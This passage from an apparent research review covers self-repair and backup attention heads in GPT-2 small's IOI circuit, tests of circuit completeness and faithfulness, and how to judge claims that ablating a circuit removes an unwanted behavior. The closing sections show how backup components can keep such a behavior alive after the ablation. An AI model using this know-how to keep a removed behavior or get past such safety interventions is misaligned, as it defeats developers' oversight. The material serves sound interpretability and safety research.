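| Growth in the gradient-based estimate | both compared | 0.938 |
| CoAx | both compared | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the answer | both compared | 0.971 |

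The paper's main comparison, 0.941 against 0.665, supports its point about ablations and gradients in the intact model. The gradient-based score does almost as well as CoAx when applied to both states, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the two states rather than from how an effect is measured.

The table also shows that a researcher who knows what to look for can find the backups in the intact model. They attend to the right name, and their outputs grow and shrink along with those of the name movers. Using attention requires knowing what the name movers do, and a researcher studying a less familiar behavior might not know what the corresponding heads do. Growth in direct effect scores highest, but it has an unfair advantage because Wang and colleagues used direct effects after the knockout to pick the backups.

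CoAx is also further from solving the problem than its ROC-AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of its top eight heads were documented backups, and its top 20 included about six of the eight documented ones. But the documented list may be incomplete, so some of the apparent mistakes could be real backups that nobody had identified.

The result depends on ablating the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance to the output. With these sets as the primary heads, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, worse than chance. A single name mover gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74. A researcher is better off supplying a few heads they are confident about than a long list of guesses.

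### How much the plain ablation hid

To test whether the backups preserved the answer, Gong and colleagues froze them at their outputs from the intact run. Ablating the name movers alone had lowered the logit difference by 0.28. With the eight documented backups also frozen, the same ablation lowered it by 0.85, so the backups had been compensating for 0.57, or about two-thirds of the damage.

Freezing CoAx's top eight heads instead caused a loss of 0.90, so by that measure the plain ablation had shown less than a quarter of the damage. Freezing eight random heads caused a loss of 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The top eight heads from the gradient-based ranking included no documented backups, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36. A large loss from freezing therefore shows that a group of heads helped to compensate, but not that they are backups.

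Before the ablation, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference. After it, the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads together rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. This second group includes the negative name movers, which stop reducing the logit difference. Finding all eight backups would therefore explain only about half of the change in the surviving heads.

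Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the heads CoAx found made the circuit respond to ablation more like the whole model. They ablated the name movers in both and compared how much logit difference each lost. For the circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24. The gap was 0.30 for the documented circuit and about 0.50 when random heads were added. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were ablated reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup, so a circuit can match the model's total loss without containing the same backups.

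### Weaker results elsewhere

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one with a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed a different standard for checking CoAx on other behaviors. They ablated a primary set of heads, froze each remaining head in turn, and measured how much further performance fell. They then checked whether CoAx, run on different prompts, ranked the remaining heads in the same order as these measurements did.

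The agreement was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but weak. The mean rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was about 0.20 for name movers and for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. The last two groups act early in the circuit, so a later head can compensate in ways other than writing the answer itself. CoAx's ranking contains some information about which heads compensate in these cases, but not enough to trust the position of an individual head.

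The team also tried eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each, they ablated four induction heads, then the ten other heads that CoAx ranked highest. This damaged the copying of repeated sequences 1.9 to 22 times as much as ablating ten random heads instead. CoAx was the best of the six methods in only four models, twice by a tiny margin. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablation did better than CoAx in three models, and the best gradient-based method was slightly ahead of CoAx on average.

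This isn't surprising, because the test rewards finding any head that matters for copying, including heads that were already copying. As Rushing and Nanda observed, induction heads don't seem to be repaired much, so they are a poor place to look for dormant backups. The experiment shows that CoAx can find important heads in larger models, but it is still unclear whether it can find dormant ones there.

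### Looking for "or" gates

CoAx requires a primary set. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for redundancy without one. They sort each component's incoming connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share.

One method runs a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Following the truth table for two routes, it classes a connection found only with noising as AND and one found only with denoising as OR. Both searches find the inputs to an ADDER gate, so it classes a connection found both times as ADDER.

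This explains why different searches based on noising can disagree about the same model. Suppose two inputs feed an OR gate. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and leaves out those that don't matter. It can remove the first input without harm, but the second is then essential, so the search keeps it. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first instead. A search that learns which connections to keep also tends to keep only one, because the second would make the circuit larger without improving its output. A gradient-based search evaluates each input while the other still works, so it can miss both.

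Chen and colleagues applied the combined method to three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than removing one found by noising alone. The combined method's circuits also varied less across random seeds. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

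Doing both searches takes roughly twice the computation of one, far less than trying every combination. But the sorting depends on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will appear only in the larger circuit and be mistaken for AND connections. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues assume that the two circuits should contain equal numbers of connections, which they chose because it gave acceptable results in their tests.

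Denoising reveals only heads that already carry the information on a normal run. A search that combines noising and denoising can therefore miss a dormant backup, just as noising alone does.

### Better gradients

Many circuit searches use gradients because ablating every component separately is too slow in a large model. For example, a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Attribution patching estimates all their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It multiplies the change an ablation would make to each activation by the gradient at that activation.

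The gradient estimate goes wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and causes later components to subtract 0.9. Ablating it lowers the score by 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated drop is 0.01, and the head looks ten times less important than it is. GradDrop corrects this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the subtraction, the estimate reflects the head's direct effect.

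GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, so 12 for GPT-2 small. The full method, AtP\*, also recalculates attention weights wherever the gradient poorly predicts how they would change. To check for anything still missed, Kramár and colleagues ablate random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

These refinements improve an estimate of the effect of ablating a single component in an otherwise intact model. That effect is zero for a fully dormant backup, so even a perfect estimate would miss it. The random-subset check estimates the same effect and also assumes that the effects of several components roughly add up, which may not hold when the model self-repairs. GradDrop produced the 0.665 in the table above, and it produced the 0.938 when applied both before and after ablating the name movers. It could therefore be a practical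 substitute for CoAx in models with too many components to ablate individually.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) deals with a form of self-repair inside an attention head. A head's attention weights add to 1, so suppressing its attention to one position increases its attention to others. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both supply a value of 1, and ignores a third that supplies 0. Its output is 1. If a researcher suppresses either of the first two positions, the head attends fully to the other and its output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher suppresses both.

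The gradient fails in the same way, because a small increase in attention to one position takes an equal amount from the other. Edin and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which includes positions that supply something different. They also hold the normalization factor constant and correct for double counting. When a score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the same input, the usual method counts that input twice, once through each quantity. In their example, removing the input lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360.

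The combined method beat previous results on a standard benchmark for finding circuits. It still needs only a modified backward pass, and it corrects for repair by attention weights and by normalization. But the name movers stay active throughout, so any later head they suppress remains suppressed. Edin and colleagues list backup heads as a separate source of self-repair.

### What noising and denoising disagree about

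The difference between noising and denoising can itself be a clue. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction

where the interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model receiving the clean prompt. It is negative if the other components make up for the loss of this one.

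In GPT-2 small, for example, pasting name mover 9.9's clean output into a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Corrupting its output in a clean run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. The interaction was −2.28. The four backups that most resemble name movers showed the same pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

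Measuring this for every head takes two sweeps through the model, so flagging possible backups this way would take very little compute. However, the measurement shows that something compensates for a head without identifying what. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of three of the four backups that resemble them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by at most 0.02, while head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Yet head 10.2's interaction with the rest of the model had been only −0.07, so a search for large negative interactions would probably have missed the head that most clearly took over.

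This also makes the documented list a less reliable benchmark for CoAx. If some heads on it have much the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, a method designed to detect growth should rank them low. The comparison is imperfect because Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a three-name prompt, while Gong and colleagues set them to zero in their main experiments. However, head 11.2 may expose a weakness in CoAx. It lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after the knockout, so it had begun to help even though the size of its effect had shrunk.

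The choice of prompts also affects the results. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51. A researcher who uses very similar prompts to keep an experiment clean may see no interaction and wrongly conclude that nothing is compensating.

### Redundant groups and readable weights

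A component with a large gradient but a small ablation effect may belong to a redundant group. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found such groups in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Each model had 16 heads and four MLP layers. Ablating the components with this mismatch one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

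That is 14 times the average single loss, but comparing it with the *sum* of the single losses would be more informative and would give a smaller ratio. The results varied greatly between the ten models. In one, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14 points. In another, ablating the components one at a time did no harm, but ablating them together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero. Accuracy counted only sequences that were entirely correct, so some of the excess loss may not reflect compensation.

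Searching this way requires one set of gradients and one ablation per component, followed by a joint ablation of the suspected components. It can find components that share work in the intact model, but not a fully dormant backup, whose gradient is zero. Ye leaves open whether the pattern extends to pretrained language models.

Examining weights avoids the problem of dormancy, because a head's weights are the same whether or not it is contributing. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, which multiplies a head's output weights by the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. This scores every pair of tokens by how strongly attending to one would promote the other. For example, a head that copies names should give each name its highest score when that name is paired with itself.

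In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified the known name movers and negative name movers, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. It needs only a list of token pairs that express the operation and doesn't run the model, so the heads it finds can include backups that have never been active on the researcher's prompts. When Elhelo and Geva ablated up to 150 heads that MAPS associated with copying names in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated the same number of random heads.

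But a head that can copy names may not do so when the name movers fail, because it also has to attend to the right name, and MAPS doesn't examine the weights that determine attention. The method is less informative about early layers, and it can't describe operations that don't map one token to another, such as signaling a position to avoid, which is most of what the S-inhibition heads do. MAPS also covers only heads, so it would miss a backup in an MLP layer.

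### Backups to the backups

Finding one set of backups doesn't rule out another. CoAx can miss further backups for the same reason that single ablations miss the first set. Suppose the model gives the same answer as long as the primary set, backup A *or* backup B works. With the primary set ablated, removing A changes nothing because B still works, and vice versa, so both score zero. In the IOI case, the seven interactions that CoAx adds up are each between one candidate and the name movers, so they don't include the interaction between two candidates.

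The real IOI backups mostly avoid this problem because each supplies only part of the answer, so ablating one still does some damage. A researcher can also repeat the search, adding the heads found in the first round to the primary set. The second round can reuse the effects measured in the intact model, so ablating the three name movers and eight backups would require 134 new runs. Each round may uncover heads that stayed dormant in earlier rounds. But a perfectly matched pair like A and B would never enter the primary set, and errors would accumulate because any unrelated heads added to the set make the ranking worse.

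One way to check the search as a whole is to ablate a large group of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 heads of the published IOI circuit, including its backups, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads had pushed toward the right name while the circuit was working, but toward the wrong one once it was ablated. So as a group they weren't a further backup on these prompts, though some may have pushed toward the right name and been outweighed by the others.

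## Testing whether a circuit account is complete

A search for backups has no clear end, because each set found could have backups of its own. A researcher can instead test whether the finished circuit still behaves like the whole model when the researcher ablates parts of it. Wang and colleagues used this as one of three tests of the IOI circuit.

### Three tests for one circuit

All three tests use F, the average logit difference over the IOI prompts. F(M) is the score of the intact model M, and F(C) is the score of the circuit C with every other attention head mean-ablated. The sign ∖ means "without", so F(M∖K) is the model's score with a set of heads K ablated.

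| Test | Difference to measure, ignoring its sign | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(M) − F(C) | small |
| Completeness | F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) | small for every subset K of the circuit |
| Minimality | F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K and v)) | for each head v, large for at least one K |

Faithfulness takes one comparison. The circuit scored 3.10 to the model's 3.56, or 87%.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit includes unnecessary heads. A head belongs in the circuit if removing it changes the circuit's score after some set K of other heads has been removed. Removing K first matters for backup heads, which have little effect while the name movers are intact. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, some narrowly. With the name movers and negative heads ablated, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's original score. Increases also count. With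 name movers 9.9 and 10.0 ablated, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11.

The completeness test repeats the faithfulness comparison after ablating the same set of heads, K, in both the circuit and the model. Faithfulness is the case where K is empty, and the other cases matter because of self-repair. A circuit that includes the name movers but not their backups can match the model almost perfectly until K includes the name movers. In general, the mismatch appears only when K includes heads whose loss triggers a response outside the circuit. Nobody knows beforehand which heads those are, so the test has to cover every subset of the circuit's heads.

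### What greedy search found

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, which Wang and colleagues judged too many to test, so they sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, ablated each class of heads in turn (all the name movers, all the S-inhibition heads and so on), and ran a greedy search. Starting with nothing ablated, the search draws ten of the circuit's heads at random, ablates the one that widens the gap most, and repeats.

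The random subsets and the classes all gave small gaps, so the circuit looked complete. Then the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. (That this matches the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

The four subsets that Wang and colleagues list each contain only four to seven heads, drawn from several classes. One consists of a negative name mover, an induction head and two heads that attend to the previous token. The team couldn't interpret these combinations, so they don't know what the circuit is missing. All four subsets include at least two of the heads in layers 2 to 5 that help detect the repeated name. Perhaps the model has substitutes for these early heads that the circuit lacks.

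The team also tested a smaller, equally faithful circuit of 13 heads that left out the backups and negative name movers. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that this circuit was incomplete, because the damaged model scored much higher than the damaged circuit. Under greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. Doubling the circuit's size had fixed the failures found by the first two tests, but not the worst ones, which greedy search found.

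Passing a sampled version of this test therefore means only that the search found no failure. An exhaustive test of the IOI circuit may be feasible. It would take 134 million runs, one of the circuit and one of the model for each subset. Gong and colleagues' search for backups did 283 runs in about six seconds, and at that speed the test would take roughly a month on one graphics processor. But every head added to a circuit doubles the number of subsets. Gong and colleagues found that adding CoAx's heads roughly halved the mismatch, but this completeness result covers only one K, the three name movers.

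### Removing the whole circuit

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argued that testing a few sampled subsets is an unreliable substitute for testing them all. They instead removed the whole circuit and checked that the model could no longer do the task, which takes much less computation. Their search method optimizes for this directly by favoring circuits whose removal leaves the model's output spread evenly over the possible answers. Other researchers have adopted the test and also call it completeness.

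The name is misleading, because the test measures whether the circuit is necessary. Wang and colleagues' version includes this case, since K can be the whole circuit, but it requires the model without the circuit to match the model with every head ablated. The two standards can give different results. The IOI circuit passes the removal test easily, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating its 26 heads did more damage than ablating all 144. By the completeness formula, this is a gap of 1.07 that the circuit account doesn't explain.

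The removal test can also miss parts of a mechanism. Removing one input of an AND gate disables it, so a circuit that contains only that input can pass. Chen and colleagues, who proposed sorting connections into gates, prove that the smallest circuit to pass the removal test has every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. The smallest faithful circuit has every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. In a model built only from such gates, a circuit that passed both tests would not omit inputs of either kind of gate.

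In a real model, two very different circuits can each pass both tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The first circuit has 1,158 connections, the second has 1,289, and they share only 96. Either circuit alone ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Removing either one lowers the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. A researcher who had found only the first circuit would have had good evidence that it was both sufficient and necessary, but no evidence that the second existed.

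Removing the first circuit makes the model fail, even though it leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place and the second circuit can do the task alone. Either the 96 shared connections are critical, or the connections that belong to neither circuit interfere with what remains of the second circuit. Accuracy after removal doesn't distinguish these explanations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism, and that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation instead of appearing only after damage. The evidence that they coexist in normal operation is weaker. The search could keep any of roughly 32,500 connections and set the rest to zero, and it found an IOI circuit with just three connections. If three connections are enough to rank one name above another, some of these circuits may reflect the search more than how the intact model works. They are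 still a problem for anyone who treats passing the two tests as proof that a circuit is unique.

### Scores that depend on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the IOI circuit using different methods.

| Change in method | Effect on measured faithfulness |
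|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. A score that high means the circuit omits something that normally suppresses the answer. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 348%, and another scored 7%.

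The order of averaging matters because prompts with a small logit difference can produce extreme percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit's total is 89% of the model's, but the average of the two percentages, 75% and 200%, is 138%. Averages also hide poor matches on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

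Even the original paper by Wang and colleagues gives inconsistent scores for the whole circuit. Its minimality table starts from a score of 2.62, which is 74% of the model's score, not the 87% the paper reports elsewhere.

Some of these choices also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces the signal with an identical one from another input. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the IOI case, a circuit tested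 with zero ablation also has to compute that the next word should be a name, whereas mean ablation supplies that information.

This may explain part of the disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues regard zero ablation as the strictest test because other replacements can leave traces of the original input. They found that earlier circuits performed close to chance when the rest of the model was zero-ablated. But in the searches that produced those circuits, ablated components still supplied their usual constant signals, so the researchers had no reason to include the sources of those signals in the circuits.

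### Testing circuits statistically

Researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out, even though the result depends on which prompts they happened to sample. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed formal tests with explicit pass marks. Three of them are strict:

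- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the model on about as many prompts as the model outscores the circuit.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the remaining score should no longer rise and fall with the intact model's score from prompt to prompt.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

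They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two were in compiled models, where the correct circuit is known. The other four were for IOI, continuing repeated text (induction), naming variables in Python documentation (docstring), and completing a date range with a later year (greater-than).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
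| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The independence test is a demanding version of the removal test, because a model's average score can collapse while some of the relevant information remains. The IOI circuit failed it, which means the rest of GPT-2 small still carries some of that information. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if researchers detect no discrepancy. Using fewer prompts makes a discrepancy harder to detect, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one.

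Shi and colleagues' minimality test also conflicts with completeness. They remove each connection while the rest of the circuit still works, so a connection to a backup head can look useless. Wang and colleagues instead count a head as necessary if it matters after others have failed. Shi and colleagues were able to remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and 50% of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those connections may be unnecessary, but a researcher who deleted them all might also delete the backups that completeness requires.

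In each of the four trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But in the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating every connection in the model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from prompts with a few key words changed, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

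### Seventy-nine heads or 189

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied these ideas to three larger models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label.

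In their account, middle-layer heads copy each example's class (pleasant or unpleasant) to the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them toward the output. Whether the readers attend to the labels at all depends partly on a signal from early heads that detect repeated labels. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, much as the negative name movers do to "Mary".

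To test the account, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all the heads they had not named with outputs from a comparable prompt. They did this only at the final position, where the model gives its answer, so the test assumes that the earlier steps work normally. The table shows the resulting margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Heads kept at the final position | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Labels like "quil" and "zorp" |
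|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the 79-head circuit keeps about 60% of the margin. The table gives 49% and 59%, and mean ablation gives 60% and 77%. Keeping a random set of the same number of heads did no better than keeping none.

The 110 extra heads came from a different set of prompts, whose labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". Many more heads can copy a familiar word than an invented one. Gao and Gao had predicted that at most ten unnamed heads in the last eight layers would matter on these prompts, but they found 37. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the range of inputs it has to cover.

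With all 189 heads, the circuit does more than twice as well as the intact model, because many of the heads left out reduce performance. Gao and Gao call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the other heads in those layers no longer lowers the margin. But by Wang and colleagues' faithfulness formula, it matches the model less closely than the smaller circuit does. The gap between circuit and model grows from 0.28 to 0.89 for one kind of label and from 0.47 to 1.26 for the other. The 189 heads may nearly complete the list of components that help produce the answer, but predicting the model's behavior also requires the missing components that have a large effect on it.

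Gao and Gao also didn't run the every-subset test, which would involve about 8 × 10⁵⁶ subsets for 189 heads. They did check one subset, the whole circuit, in a version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions. Removing the 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00, and removing every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00. The close match leaves little room for a backup among the other heads at that position on those prompts, but it doesn't show what happens when only some of the readers fail.

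The results also depended on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao replaced the missing heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads. In an earlier version of the experiment, they accidentally took replacements from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of invented labels. Those replacements still contained the pattern the model needed, so the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 when it actually fell short by 0.28.

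### Whether a large circuit still explains anything

A circuit of 189 heads is not excessively large for Qwen3-4B. It contains 16% of the model's heads, while the IOI circuit contains 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. But nobody can follow 189 separate descriptions, so the explanation has to describe the few roles that the heads fill.

Gao and Gao argue that the list of heads could never have been short. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so producing a margin of 1.3 takes at least seven heads, and in practice many more. When they removed 17 of the 20 main readers and amplified the other three fourfold, the model recovered only part of the loss, so the removed heads must have contributed information that the other three lacked, as well as strength.

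An account based on roles can still make predictions that fail. Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how much attention each reader gives to matching labels. Its predictions were fairly good when only one label matched, with a median error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On prompts with eighteen examples, the error was 0.15, about twice the limit they had set in advance. They also set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand to perform the main roles, and it reproduced the basic behavior. This is good evidence that the roles fit together as described, though a trained model may also do other things.

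The unexplained part of the behavior is spread across many heads that each have a small effect. Gao and Gao removed each of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers of Qwen3-4B separately at the final position, and 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02. Removing all the heads not named in the 79-head account together lowered its result by between 0.16 and 0.29, and the researchers found no distinct role for these heads. A strictly complete circuit would have to include hundreds of them, which would make it more than half of the model but explain almost nothing more about how the model picks a label.

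## Judging a claim that removing the circuit removes the behavior

An account of how a model picks a label can be good even if it leaves out hundreds of weak heads. A claim that removing a circuit removes a behavior has to meet a different standard, because everything the account left out still runs after the removal.

Suppose a developer identifies the heads that produce an unwanted behavior, ablates them permanently and releases the resulting model. The public then runs only the ablated model, in which the backup heads contribute on every prompt. An explanation of the intact model loses little by omitting backup heads that hardly contribute there, but the same heads can make the removal claim false by producing the behavior after the ablation. For example, ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers lowers the odds in favor of the right name only from about 35 to 1 to about 29 to 1. Wang and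 colleagues were right about what those heads do in the intact model, but a developer who removed them would barely have changed the model's behavior.

Someone judging a removal claim can work through it in this order:

1. Fix the behavior, the inputs, the metric and how much of the behavior may remain.
2. Ablate the circuit and, separately, a control set of the same size.
3. Measure the damage to other tasks.
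4. Look for backups, and test inputs that played no part in finding the circuit.
5. Train the ablated model further and test it again.
6. Word the claim so that it covers only what the tests covered.

### How much may remain

Necessity claims are usually about how far a score falls, but a claim that the behavior is gone has to be judged by the score that remains. An 80% fall in the IOI logit difference would be strong evidence that a circuit matters. But it would only reduce the difference from 3.56 to 0.71, so the model would still favor the right name by about 2 to 1 and would not have lost the behavior.

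With rare behaviors, the number of test runs limits how strong the claim can be. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. That limit may be good enough for a research result, but at a 3% rate, a model that answers a million similar requests would misbehave about 30,000 times.

Removing a circuit should bring the behavior down to chance, not to the lowest possible score. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads of the IOI circuit were still in place, but the name movers now pushed toward the wrong name, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. A model that had lost the ability would pick the right name about half the time. The pruned model still distinguished the two names, since choosing the one it ranked lower would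 give the right answer about 82% of the time. Besides being at chance, the score after a removal should pass Shi and colleagues' independence test.

In Faumi's result, the deletion ruined IOI performance without removing any head in the circuit, so a large drop in performance doesn't show that the deleted parts were doing the task.

### Ablating the circuit and a control

Some of the clearest evidence that a circuit can be both sufficient and necessary comes from models built to have simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The team expected this to make a model less likely to use more neurons than it needs for a concept,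 which should also leave less room for spare copies.

They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else fixed at its average over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (single neurons or single channels of the residual stream and attention heads) and 9 connections.

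This search shows that the circuits are sufficient for the tasks. When the team ablated only the circuits, performance on the tasks became much worse, even though the circuits were a tiny fraction of the model. Together, the search and the ablation rule out a strong backup for these tasks under mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a fairly lenient test of sufficiency. Resample ablation, a stricter test, was much harder to pass in early experiments. Their sparse models are also small, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The team doesn't expect the method to produce a fully interpretable frontier model. They suggest building sparse counterparts of existing models for narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

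Sparse models can have redundant routes too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits for 16 prompts written in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's prediction. Ablating the circuit cut the right word's probability at least fivefold for only 11 of them. On some prompts, a small circuit was enough to produce the word, but the word kept much of its probability when that circuit was ablated.

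As a control, the researchers ablated 11 random neurons, which left one target word's probability at 99.8% of its original value. This rules out that losing any 11 neurons would have been enough. But the random neurons may have contributed nothing on that prompt, which makes the control a weak test. A stricter control would ablate neurons that are as active as the circuit's, or whose removal disturbs the residual stream by the same amount.

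### Damage to other tasks

A developer could remove almost any behavior by ablating most of the model. A removal claim is useful only if the model can still do other things. A random control doesn't test whether it can, but Li and Subramani test this by ablating the circuits of other tasks.

They studied six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects described in the prompt, and easy and hard science exam questions. Their five models come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, and another from individual MLP neurons.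 They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use modified gradients to approximate the effect of replacing an activation.

They then zero-ablated each circuit, measured accuracy on 200 new examples, and calculated

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

The control is a random set of heads and MLP layers from outside the circuit, with the same number of each as the circuit. If a model scores 90% when intact, 81% without the control set and 27% without the circuit, necessity is (81 − 27) ÷ 90 = 0.6.

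To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average it lost when they ablated each of the other five circuits separately. For example, if addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without one of the others, the specificity gap is 2 points. Finally, to measure consistency, they identified the parts of the model that were important for a single example and calculated what share of them belonged to the task's circuit. The table gives averages for the first two measures and medians for consistency.

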